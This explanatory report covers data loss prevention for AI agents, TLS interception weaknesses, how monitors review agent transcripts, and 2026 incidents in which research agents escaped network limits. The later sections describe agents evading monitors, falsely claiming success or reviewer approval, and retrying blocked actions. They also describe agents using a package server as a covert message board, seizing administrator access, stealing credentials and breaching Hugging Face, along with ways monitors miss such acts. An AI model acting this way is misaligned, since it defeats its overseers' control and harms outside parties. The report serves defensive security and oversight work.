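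*Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013) uses skip-grams, which are groups of words that may have other words between them, to detect rephrased text. This method can still find a match after someone inserts a word, but not after a complete rewrite. The paper also criticizes earlier fingerprinting methods for ignoring documents that aren't confidential. If a secret contract shares its standard legal clauses with a hundred public ones, a fingerprint of those clauses will raise an alarm whenever anyone sends one of those public contracts.

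The last method is a trained classifier, a statistical model that learns from examples of confidential and ordinary documents and scores each outgoing message. It can recognize a document that nobody has fingerprinted, and sometimes a paraphrase of one. But it misses some leaks and flags some harmless messages. Somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, and a lower score catches more leaks but also stops more harmless messages.

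| Method | Copied excerpt | Light edits | Paraphrase or translation | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Finds data in a fixed format | Usually still works | Finds numbers and keys that survive unchanged | Misses it |
| Exact fingerprint of a file | Misses it, unless it is the whole file | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Partial fingerprint | Finds it | Usually finds it | Usually misses it | Misses it |
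| Classifier | Usually finds it | Usually finds it | Sometimes finds it | Misses it |

In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, Kevin Borders and Atul Prakash judged data loss prevention (DLP) software effective against accidental leaks and those in plain text, but "fundamentally unable to detect encrypted information flows". An operator could block everything the software can't read, but that would also block some legitimate files.

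Paraphrasing is a bigger problem with agents than with employees. An employee who wants to disguise a document has to rewrite it, but summarizing, translating and converting files are among the most common jobs people give to agents, so an agent can get confidential material past a fingerprint without anyone intending it. Pattern matching works better on such text, because a card number usually stays the same in a summary or translation.

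### How much information web traffic can carry

DLP can't recognize well-disguised data, so Borders and Prakash set out to measure how much information could be leaving, whatever its form, in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (2009). Borders described the method and a field test in a patent application filed the same year, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*.

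The method relies on web requests being mostly predictable. A browser sends the same description of itself each time, returns identifiers that the site gave it earlier, and mostly requests addresses that were linked on the previous page. The software predicts each request's contents and counts only the differences from that prediction, plus a few bits for the request's timing and the choice of link.

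Borders tested this on ten volunteers' ordinary browsing over 30 days, which produced 507,505 requests to 7,052 sites. The average request was 980 bytes. Standard compression software, which removes repetition but doesn't predict what a browser will do, reduced that to 132 bytes, and the new method reduced it to 15.8 bytes.

Each volunteer made about 1,700 requests a day, so these averages come to roughly 1.7 MB of raw requests per person per day, of which 27 KB was unpredictable. A disguised leak of 100 KB would add 6% to the raw total but make the unpredictable part almost five times as large. Smaller leaks would still be hard to notice, because 27 KB can hold more than 800 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

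The test measured how much unpredictable information normal browsing contains, not how many leaks the method would catch. Borders assumed the sample contained no leaks from spyware. The volunteers were colleagues, friends and family, and the software ignored the contents of their webmail to protect their privacy. Requests also varied a lot around the average, and those the software couldn't predict often came to a few hundred bytes each.

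The results depend heavily on how well the software predicts requests. An earlier version, which found links only by reading each page's HTML, counted 73.3 bytes per request in a half-hour webmail session. The later version also ran the scripts on each page and counted 7.8 bytes. Websites have changed a great deal since 2009, so these figures may not hold today. The software also has to read the requests, which now generally requires TLS interception.

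This method would suit an agent that checks the same service every hour, because nearly all of its traffic is predictable, but not one that writes emails or comments. Borders and Prakash warned that email is a poor fit because most of the information is in the body, which can contain anything. An operator who knows that an agent sent 4 KB of new text can put an upper limit on the leak, but can't tell from the size whether the text was harmless.

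### Tests with agents

*AgentRaft* (2026) studies "data over-exposure", in which an agent sends more than the user meant to share and more than the task needs. In its example, a user asks an agent to find the payment date in a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The tool that opens the log returns the whole log, including sensitive financial details, and the agent may pass some of that on. DLP software might catch an account number in the email, but nothing in the email would show that the user wanted to share only a date.

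To find such cases, *AgentRaft* generates realistic requests that exercise all of an agent's tools, then traces the data from one tool to the next. An operator could run this kind of test before deployment, when a mistake exposes no real data.

*Silent Egress* (2026) monitored agents' network traffic and found sensitive data leaving through tool calls. Checks on the agents' written answers missed these leaks. This supports putting DLP at the network exit or tool gateway instead of checking only what the agent tells its user.

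*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) studies two techniques that suit a chokepoint. The first is to plant canary credentials, fake keys that no legitimate task needs, so if one appears in an outgoing message, something has almost certainly gone wrong. The second is to keep a running total of what an agent has revealed over a conversation, to catch a secret sent in pieces too small to trigger an alarm individually. The researchers tested the running total on a small synthetic benchmark, which is too little evidence to predict how it would perform on a company's real traffic.

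### The arithmetic of rare leaks

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 leaks data, and the detector catches 99% of leaks but also flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it would catch about 10 leaks and flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

In general, if p is the share of requests that leak data, d is the share of leaks that the software detects, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

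share of alerts that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

When leaks are this rare, the result depends mainly on how p compares with f. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Alerts per million requests | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,010 | 0.1% |
| The software catches every leak | 10,010 | 0.1% |
| It flags 0.1% of harmless requests | 1,010 | 1% |
| It flags 0.01% of harmless requests | 110 | 9% |
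| It flags 0.001% of harmless requests | 20 | 50% |
| It inspects only the riskiest tenth of requests, which includes every leak | 1,010 | 1% |
| A second, independent check with the same accuracy must agree | 110 | 9% |

Twenty people browsing like Borders' volunteers would make about a million requests in a month. At five minutes per alert, checking the original 10,010 alerts would take 834 hours, enough to occupy more than five full-time analysts for the month, and would find ten leaks. Analysts with that workload would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them properly, much as Claude Code's users approved almost everything when prompted too often.

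Catching the last 1% of leaks hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, so an operator should first reduce false alarms. Fingerprints of the company's own account numbers will flag fewer harmless messages than a pattern that matches any number of the right length. Canary credentials should cause almost no false alarms, though they reveal only leaks that include a canary.

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same documents may both wrongly flag the same legal boilerplate. Combining a classifier with a rule about who may receive a document is more promising, because a harmless message is less likely to fail both checks.

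Grouping alerts also saves work, though it doesn't make the software more accurate. If an agent is stuck in a loop and sends the same harmless file 500 times, an analyst can dismiss all 500 alerts at once.

The operator could avoid the queue by blocking every flagged request automatically, but then false alarms would interrupt the agents' work. If each harmless request has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, a task that needs 100 such requests has a 37% chance of finishing without a block (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

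The rate of one leak in 100,000 is an assumption. If attackers targeted a company's agents so heavily that one request in 1,000 leaked data, a much larger share of the same software's alerts, about 9%, would be real. An operator who doesn't know the true rate can estimate it by having someone examine a random sample of alerts and some of the traffic that the software let through.

### What decryption did to connections

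A proxy that intercepts TLS has to check each site's identity as carefully as a good browser would. According to the US-CERT alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, a program behind such a proxy can verify only its own connection to the proxy. If the proxy accepts an impostor's certificate, the agent cannot tell. The impostor then receives whatever the agent sends, along with any key the proxy adds.

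*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how often interception products weakened real connections. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a characteristic list of the encryption methods it supports. If a connection supposedly comes from Firefox but lists methods that Firefox has never supported, another program has probably intercepted it. The researchers looked for such mismatches in 7.75 billion connections and compared the security of each intercepted connection with what the browser would have achieved by itself.

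| Traffic | Share intercepted | Intercepted connections with weaker security | Intercepted connections with severe flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites, all interception | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Shopping sites, network equipment only | Not given | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Cloudflare, which delivers other companies' websites | 10.9% (US) | 45.3% | 16.0% |

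A severe flaw lets an attacker on the network intercept and decrypt the connection. Much of the interception came from antivirus programs on people's own computers. Network equipment is the closest match to an agent's proxy and has the highest share of severe flaws. The researchers identified this equipment by labels that some proxies add to requests, so the sample may not represent all such equipment.

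Interception improved security for 14% of the intercepted Cloudflare connections, largely because some proxies used safer encryption than the outdated browsers behind them. It improved security for only 0.9% of the connections through network equipment.

The team also tested twelve corporate products with their default settings. Eleven made connections less secure. Five of those introduced severe flaws, and three of the five didn't check certificates properly. The twelfth avoided the problem by copying the browser's choice of encryption methods.

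A later study found more basic mistakes. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, tested 13 products, again with default settings, and four didn't check certificates at all. Three came with a ready-made private key for issuing certificates, identical in every copy of the product, so an attacker who extracted it from one copy could impersonate websites to another customer's users. One of the three didn't create a new key during installation, although its documentation said it did. Nine products stored their private keys unencrypted.

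### Whether the faults have been fixed

After Durumeric and colleagues reported their findings to companies in August 2016, some released fixes, but many didn't reply. Several argued that secure settings were the customer's responsibility and refused to change their defaults. Untangle, a firewall maker, said it had already dealt with the problems. Waked and colleagues found that the 2017 version of its firewall had dropped one obsolete encryption method but kept other weak ones. The 2018 version gave identical results.

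WebTitan's product checked certificates incorrectly in 2016 and didn't check them at all in 2017 and 2018. Its 2018 version fixed a separate flaw but began accepting a protocol from the 1990s. Customers of these two companies couldn't assume that an update had solved the problem.

Interception was still commonplace in 2019, according to Fisher and Valenta, in *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, which introduced two Cloudflare tools for measuring it.

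More recent results are better for two free proxies that an agent's operator might well use. In *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors*, Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone (2024) report tests from 2022 on mitmproxy, Squid and two antivirus products. Both proxies rejected self-signed certificates, certificates from unknown issuers and certificates with invalid signatures. In these cases the antivirus products usually showed a warning and let the user continue, which is a poor safeguard for an agent working unattended.

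Both proxies accepted revoked certificates. A website's owner may have a certificate revoked because someone stole its secret key, and a proxy that still accepts the certificate would let the thief impersonate the site. One of the antivirus products also accepted revoked certificates, and the other rejected them only with some web server software.

These tests suggest that well-maintained proxies now get the basic checks right. They don't show whether the corporate products from the earlier studies have improved, because Berbecaru and colleagues tested different software. An operator can check a particular proxy by using it to visit test sites with deliberately faulty certificates, as Durumeric and colleagues recommend. Repeating the test after every update would be sensible.

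The operator can also decrypt only some of the traffic. If an agent is allowed to visit 12 sites but can post text to only three, decrypting the traffic to those three lets DLP inspect the posts and leaves the agent's connections to the other nine unaltered. The agent could still send data to one of the nine by putting it in the address of a page it requests, so this works best when the operator trusts those sites and their owners.

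### From employees to agents

The findings about interception apply most directly to agents, because the faults were in the proxies and didn't depend on who sent the traffic. The findings about DLP apply less well, and some differences between the two settings may make DLP work better for agents while others may make it work worse.

Narrow tasks make inspection easier. An employee may have good reasons to email almost anyone about almost anything, but an agent that sends payment dates to an auditor needs only one recipient and a few characters of text. A tool gateway can allow messages in that format and block all others. The gateway would then prevent the over-exposure in *AgentRaft*'s example without having to recognize financial data, and DLP would have much less to inspect.

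Copies of an agent also behave more uniformly than employees do. If a company runs 1,000 copies and their standard greeting triggers a false alarm, correcting one rule removes the problem for all of them. But if one copy paraphrases a confidential document in a way that the software misses, the others are likely to do the same.

AI agents act so fast that people have little time to react. Darinor's *How AI Agents Exfiltrate Data* (2026), an opinion article that offers no measurements, describes a hypothetical agent that copies 300 customer records a minute. At that rate, the agent would copy another 1,500 records while an analyst spent five minutes on the first alert. DLP for agents should therefore hold suspicious messages until someone reviews them, instead of letting them through and raising an alarm.

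A warning often makes an employee stop and think, but an agent trying to finish its task may reword a blocked message and send it again. If each new version had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure is only an illustration. An operator can prevent long runs of retries by suspending an agent after a few refusals.

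Coding and research agents benefit least from these advantages. They need access to many sites, and they write free text in search queries, bug reports and comments, often about confidential material they have just summarized. DLP software usually lacks the context to judge whether that text should leave the company, as does a gateway that receives only the tool call.

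## How well monitors spot harmful actions in agent records

A monitor that reads an agent's whole record can compare each action with the task and the steps that led up to it, which DLP software lacks the context to do. But the volume of records makes this difficult. In September 2026, Anthropic reported searching about 481 million transcripts, each a record of one model run, for signs that the model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. One person working full time would need about 4,000 years to read them at a minute each.

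Companies review records in stages. A filter that needs little compute checks every record, a stronger model examines what the filter flags, and people read the few cases that remain. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they may be working against their operators, propose routing an untrusted model's actions through monitors of this kind.

### Two searches of old transcripts

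Anthropic's first search, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which models had broken into real systems. To get the news out quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

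The second search covered 481 million transcripts. Its first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That is reassuring about similar incidents, but all four came from tests built by the same outside company. A different kind of incident might not have left the signs the first stage looked for, and Claude would then never have reviewed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. Slow detection therefore also delays the report.

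### Routine monitoring

In an April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it monitors its own staff's agents. An output monitor reads what the agent writes, including its reasoning. A full-record monitor also reads the prompt, which for an agent usually includes the task and the steps so far. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is expensive for a filter, and this may be why Anthropic uses the full-record monitor on only a sample of the traffic.

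The full-record monitor flags about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. A second automated stage discards 95% of those flags and summarizes the rest, and researchers read about 50 runs a week. If the monitor checked 100,000 exchanges in a week, it would flag about 1,000, and the second stage would keep about 50. Because harmful actions are rare, most flags are false alarms, as they are with data loss prevention (DLP) tools.

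The table shows Anthropic's test results for a version of the full-record monitor that reasons before answering. In the SHADE-Arena benchmark, agents attempt a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. MonitorBench is a benchmark for monitors. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, with agents that reason first | 97% flagged |
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% flagged |
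| Real internal transcripts of reckless or insecure actions | 5 of 7 flagged |
| Hard cases from MonitorBench | 87% flagged |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | 63% flagged |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% flagged |
| Medium-effort attacks on the monitor by a METR employee | 7.5 of 10 strategies largely failed |
| The METR employee's best attack | Almost never flagged |

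Detection drops sharply when a harmful action appears in a long, otherwise harmless record. Anthropic considers the 32% result less relevant to its own system, which runs the monitor many times while the agent works and therefore often checks an action soon after it happens.

The METR employee's results are more worrying. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to find the best attack without help, but concedes its monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". It also uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models. In a few small tests, Anthropic gave a monitor model a reason to overlook another copy's misbehavior. It saw nothing concerning, but admits the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

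Flagging a harmful action doesn't help if the next stage discards the flag. Anthropic added five transcripts from a staged attack to a day's traffic, and four reached the reviewers. With only five transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. In real use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage, which concentrated on more catastrophic risks, dropped both.

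OpenAI has also published results from live use. According to IT Brief UK, it monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because OpenAI's staff were testing the system, and none triggered the most serious kind. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, plus some they hadn't. But harm that both the employees and the monitor missed wouldn't show up in this comparison.

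*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives much higher rates. Of 8,600 real coding sessions, around 2% included severe cases of evading a monitor, and a similar share included severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The two sets of figures cover different agents and use different definitions, so they don't contradict each other. A company that reserves its alerts for the gravest behavior will report fewer cases than researchers who count false claims of success.

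### What sampling leaves out

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that 186-page document, lists how much traffic the full-record monitor covered by the summer. It read 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and roughly 0.02% of the rest.

Each sampled call normally comes with the record of the run so far, so the monitor can catch a harmful action by sampling that call or any later one in the same run. If it samples calls at random at rate r, and the run has n calls from the harmful one onward, the chance that it reads at least one of them is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

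| Sampling rate | 1 call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Sampling works badly when the harm comes near the end of a run. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company's website at action 1,816 of about 2,074 and attacked it. A monitor that sampled 0.2% of the remaining 258 actions would have had about a 40% chance of reading at least one. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%.

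According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee's agents were not being monitored when one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic found out from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to check. A chokepoint would have recorded any traffic these agents sent outside, but it might not have recorded deletions on an internal cluster.

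### Before or after the action

A blocking monitor has to check each tool call before it runs, so the agent waits for every check, and a false alarm interrupts its work. A monitor that reviews records later can take longer and use the outcome of the run, and its false alarms take up only reviewers' time. But it can't undo anything, and Anthropic calls later review unsuitable for irreversible actions.

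Blocking can also require much more processing. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads the whole record before every call reads about 5 million tokens in total, while one that reads it once at the end reads only 100,000. Software can narrow this gap by reusing earlier processing. Checking fewer calls also reduces the work. OpenAI's auto-review, in which a second model checks a coding agent's tool calls, covers only calls that need elevated permissions. Claude Code's auto mode, which works similarly, skips actions that a rule already allows.

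Anthropic defends later review partly by arguing that a model that misbehaves will probably do so repeatedly. If a model has many opportunities to attack and takes each one with the same independent probability, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37%, whatever that probability is. The model will therefore more likely than not attack either never or at least twice. But the remaining 63% includes the chance that it never attacks. At the probability that makes a single attack most likely, a model that attacks at all has only a 42% chance of attacking more than once, and one irreversible attack may be enough to do serious harm.

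Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic mostly checked its evaluations by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape from a test environment. If the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode, by contrast, denies the action, gives the agent a reason and lets it try something else.

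OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its reasoning monitor finds something concerning. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days, but some important steps in OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face breach are only minutes apart, so an attack can progress a lot within an hour.

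### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The monitor can be less capable than the agent. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that the older model GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model. This supports using cheaper models in the early stages of review.

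Developers can ruin this evidence by training against it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehavior and taught the model to hide its intent. When Anthropic added a blocking classifier to some of its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

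A company that runs agents on another company's model may not receive the model's full reasoning. Anthropic has summarized its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4, partly to make the models harder to copy, according to rud.is. A monitor at the customer's gateway would have to rely on the agent's actions and those summaries, so the laboratories' results may overstate how well it would spot harmful actions.

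Reasoning can also mislead a monitor, and Anthropic found a clear example when it tested its monitors on the 2026 incidents.

### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of its first three incidents. All three happened in exercises where the model had to break into a test machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was incorrectly told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

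| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers (blocking) | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode (blocking) | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions |
| Full-record monitor (later review) | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

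The full-record monitor, which by then ran on Claude Opus 4.8, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and treated the actions as permitted. It flagged them about as often as the April version had flagged ordinary work. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50% of them.

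The internal research model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real system, which is why the monitor flagged the incident. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it without those remarks, perhaps because the rest of the transcript gave little sign of harm.

Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and keeping any flag from either run would therefore probably have caught all three incidents. It would also cost up to twice as much and raise more false alarms. This failure could happen even if Mythos 5 wasn't trying to deceive the monitor. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as biased toward conclusions that let it continue, and a monitor that relies on that reasoning will repeat the mistake.

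The cyber classifiers have the best results in the table but are the least informative, because they are meant to stop people from using Claude for attacks, and the exercises were attacks by design. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They also flagged many actions the model took before it reached the internet. They would have prevented the incidents by blocking the tests themselves, which is why Anthropic leaves them off during such tests.

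Auto mode has the opposite problem. Its instructions exempt the intended activities of a security exercise from blocking, and the internal model's attack looked much like a normal exercise, so auto mode blocked only 7% of the actions. After three denials in a row, auto mode prompts the user for a decision. If denials were independent, any three consecutive actions would have a 29% chance of triggering that prompt at the 66% rate, but only a 0.03% chance at the 7% rate. Real denials probably cluster, so these figures are rough.

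Blocking an action also affects what the agent does next. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the blocked action and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block. The internal model rarely continued after a block, but auto mode didn't block it often enough to rely on this.

Anthropic also reports that its new classifier for escape attempts "reliably" catches the behavior in these incidents. The company built the classifier in response to them, so it should at least catch that behavior.

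OpenAI ran similar tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments on a set of the runs involved, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running then. OpenAI had been using such monitors mainly on its internal coding agents and much less on research work, where the breach began.

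### Why these tests are weaker than live ones

Testing a monitor on a past attack can show that it is able to recognize that attack, but this is much weaker evidence of how it would have performed at the time. The people who choose the monitor and write its instructions already know what the attack looked like, which may influence them even if they try not to tailor the monitor to it. Such tests also include only incidents that somebody found, which are probably easier to detect than the ones nobody has noticed.

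False alarms are another gap in the evidence. A monitor that flagged every action would pass any test that contained only attacks. Judging OpenAI's claim about its reasoning monitor would also require knowing how many other alerts the security team would have received that week.

Even a correct alert helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt that they will. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity. They traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another alert on July 5 led OpenAI to take the service offline and fix some flaws, but the tests resumed two days later. Staff might have responded the same way to an earlier warning from the reasoning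 monitor, although that warning could have shown the agents' intentions more clearly. OpenAI's rule of pausing unless staff can rule out a real problem is a sensible way to address this risk.

Anthropic's reviewers have made comparable mistakes. The company's automated checks flag flawed training environments, such as tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them.

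Planting harmful examples in live traffic avoids several of these problems, because the whole system has to find them among real work and false alarms. Anthropic did this for the second stage of its pipeline, using five transcripts. Repeating the test with several hundred varied transcripts, without warning the reviewers, would give a far better estimate than any replay.

### A monitor that was off for eleven months

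These results apply only when the monitor is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on traffic from contractors who give feedback on its answers. rud.is puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000.

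The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so reviewers received no flags. Anthropic later had another model review the stored transcripts. Excluding deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. This review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts separately from the classifiers' log.

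These classifiers monitored people's requests rather than an agent's actions, but a monitor at a single exit could fail in the same way. If one setting controls both the check and its record, a mistake or an intruder can remove both at once for every agent behind that exit. The operator can store the raw traffic somewhere the monitor's settings don't affect, and every hour send a harmless test message through the monitor that should trigger a flag. If no flag comes back, the gateway can stop the agents' outgoing traffic until someone finds out why.

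## Case reports from 2026: agents that got out past their network limits

OpenAI's research agents had no direct route to the internet. Between May and July 2026 some of them got out anyway, mostly through a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. OpenAI has published an account of the incident with dates, which makes it an unusually well-documented test of a network with only a few permitted exits.

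The agents ran in sandboxes and fetched software from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. The server collected packages from public registries, so the agents never had to contact the registries directly. In some runs, they could also read web pages through a cache with central rules. OpenAI wanted this setup to keep agents away from forbidden destinations and to show what each model was doing on the network. But the server and the cache could both reach the internet, so either could have given agents an indirect path to it.

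### How the package server became the way out

In May, agents in training turned to the package server when they were stuck. On May 8, an agent needed files from Google Drive, which it couldn't reach, and tried to make the server fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On May 12, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, ending with "upload if found!" Other agents discovered such notes the next day and began adding their own, using the server as a message board. The credential OpenAI had given the agents for fetching packages also let them leave files, so they didn't need a software flaw to do this.

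By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. The same day, other agents found six Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online and misused the web cache to send data to Hugging Face with them. One agent set up a small relay there, and five minutes later an agent ran a Google search through it. This activity shows that a service meant for reading web pages could also write to them. OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July breach.

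| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, a team saw message-board activity and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | Staff traced an alert to the agents but let the tests continue |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server until it stopped working | Found the intrusion, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
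| July 7 | | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nothing reported |
| July 9 | Tried to connect directly, then went through the server | Network controls refused the direct attempt |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing reported |
| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests |
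| July 20 | | Linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach and cut their network access |

The rebuild fixed the problems OpenAI knew about. Staff removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the types of request agents could make. On July 6, the rebuilt server blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. Agents got through it less than two days after it came online, using a flaw nobody had known about. They also started another message board in a part of the server never meant to hold messages, which Lampson would have called a covert channel.

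More than 50 agents were posting on the new board within a few hours, according to METR. About 1,200 used it between July 7 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

Most of these agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason more. An operator can prevent some attempts to get past the network limits by removing impossible tasks, but real work will always include some tasks that an agent can't finish.

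### One exit held and another failed

Late on July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package server.

The direct controls worked even though the agent controlled its own machine, which is good evidence for enforcing network limits somewhere the agent can't change them. The package server failed because it could make connections that the agents couldn't, and the agents found ways to use that access. By Anderson's rule, this access made the server part of the security mechanism, so it should have been small enough to analyze completely. But a package server has to handle many kinds of requests and files. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in this one, and on July 13 they took control of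 the rebuilt version too.

The server could also reach sites it didn't need for installing packages, such as a public bug tracker that agents used it to open. A firewall around the server that allowed only the necessary registries would probably have blocked that connection and many others. It might not have closed the route completely, because the agents also kept files and stolen credentials in somebody's account on an outside software-hosting platform. The server could fetch software from that platform, so the allowlist might well have included it.

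Harmful material could also come in through the server, which was supposed to protect agents from the public registries. From July 9, agents planted a doctored program in its cache under the name of a trusted one. The server could have delivered that program to other runs, but OpenAI found no evidence that any of them used it.

### One credential for many agents

Many of the research runs shared a single credential for the package server by design, so the server couldn't use it to tell one agent from another, even though OpenAI had listed poor attribution among the risks it wanted to control. The credential also gave the agents a place to exchange messages, and on June 26 they used it as a starting point for taking administrator control.

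This case fits Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about shared machinery. The server let runs that should have been separate pass information to one another, and a single flaw gave all of them a way out. When an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, it posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could get them.

Removing the shared credential didn't separate the runs, because they still used the same server. On July 19, the day of the alert, agents running a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a part of the server that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. After the alert, staff disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

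### What the alerts missed

None of the three alerts that OpenAI describes came from detecting forbidden internet traffic. The June alert was about agents scanning the internal network. On July 5, staff investigated after the package server had stopped working under the load. The July 19 alert was about unusual use of the server's accounts. By then, traffic to the internet had been leaving through the server for weeks, and it may have looked like the server's normal activity.

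People also failed to pass on what they knew. One team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around May 26, a month before the first alert. Yet in early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't understand what the board was or why it mattered.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on July 20, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Hugging Face's records identified the shared server, so OpenAI had to work out which agents were responsible.

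Records were much more useful after the agents got out. OpenAI could date May's events to the minute, including requests that had gone through the web cache. The records existed while they were still getting out, but didn't lead anyone to stop the agents.

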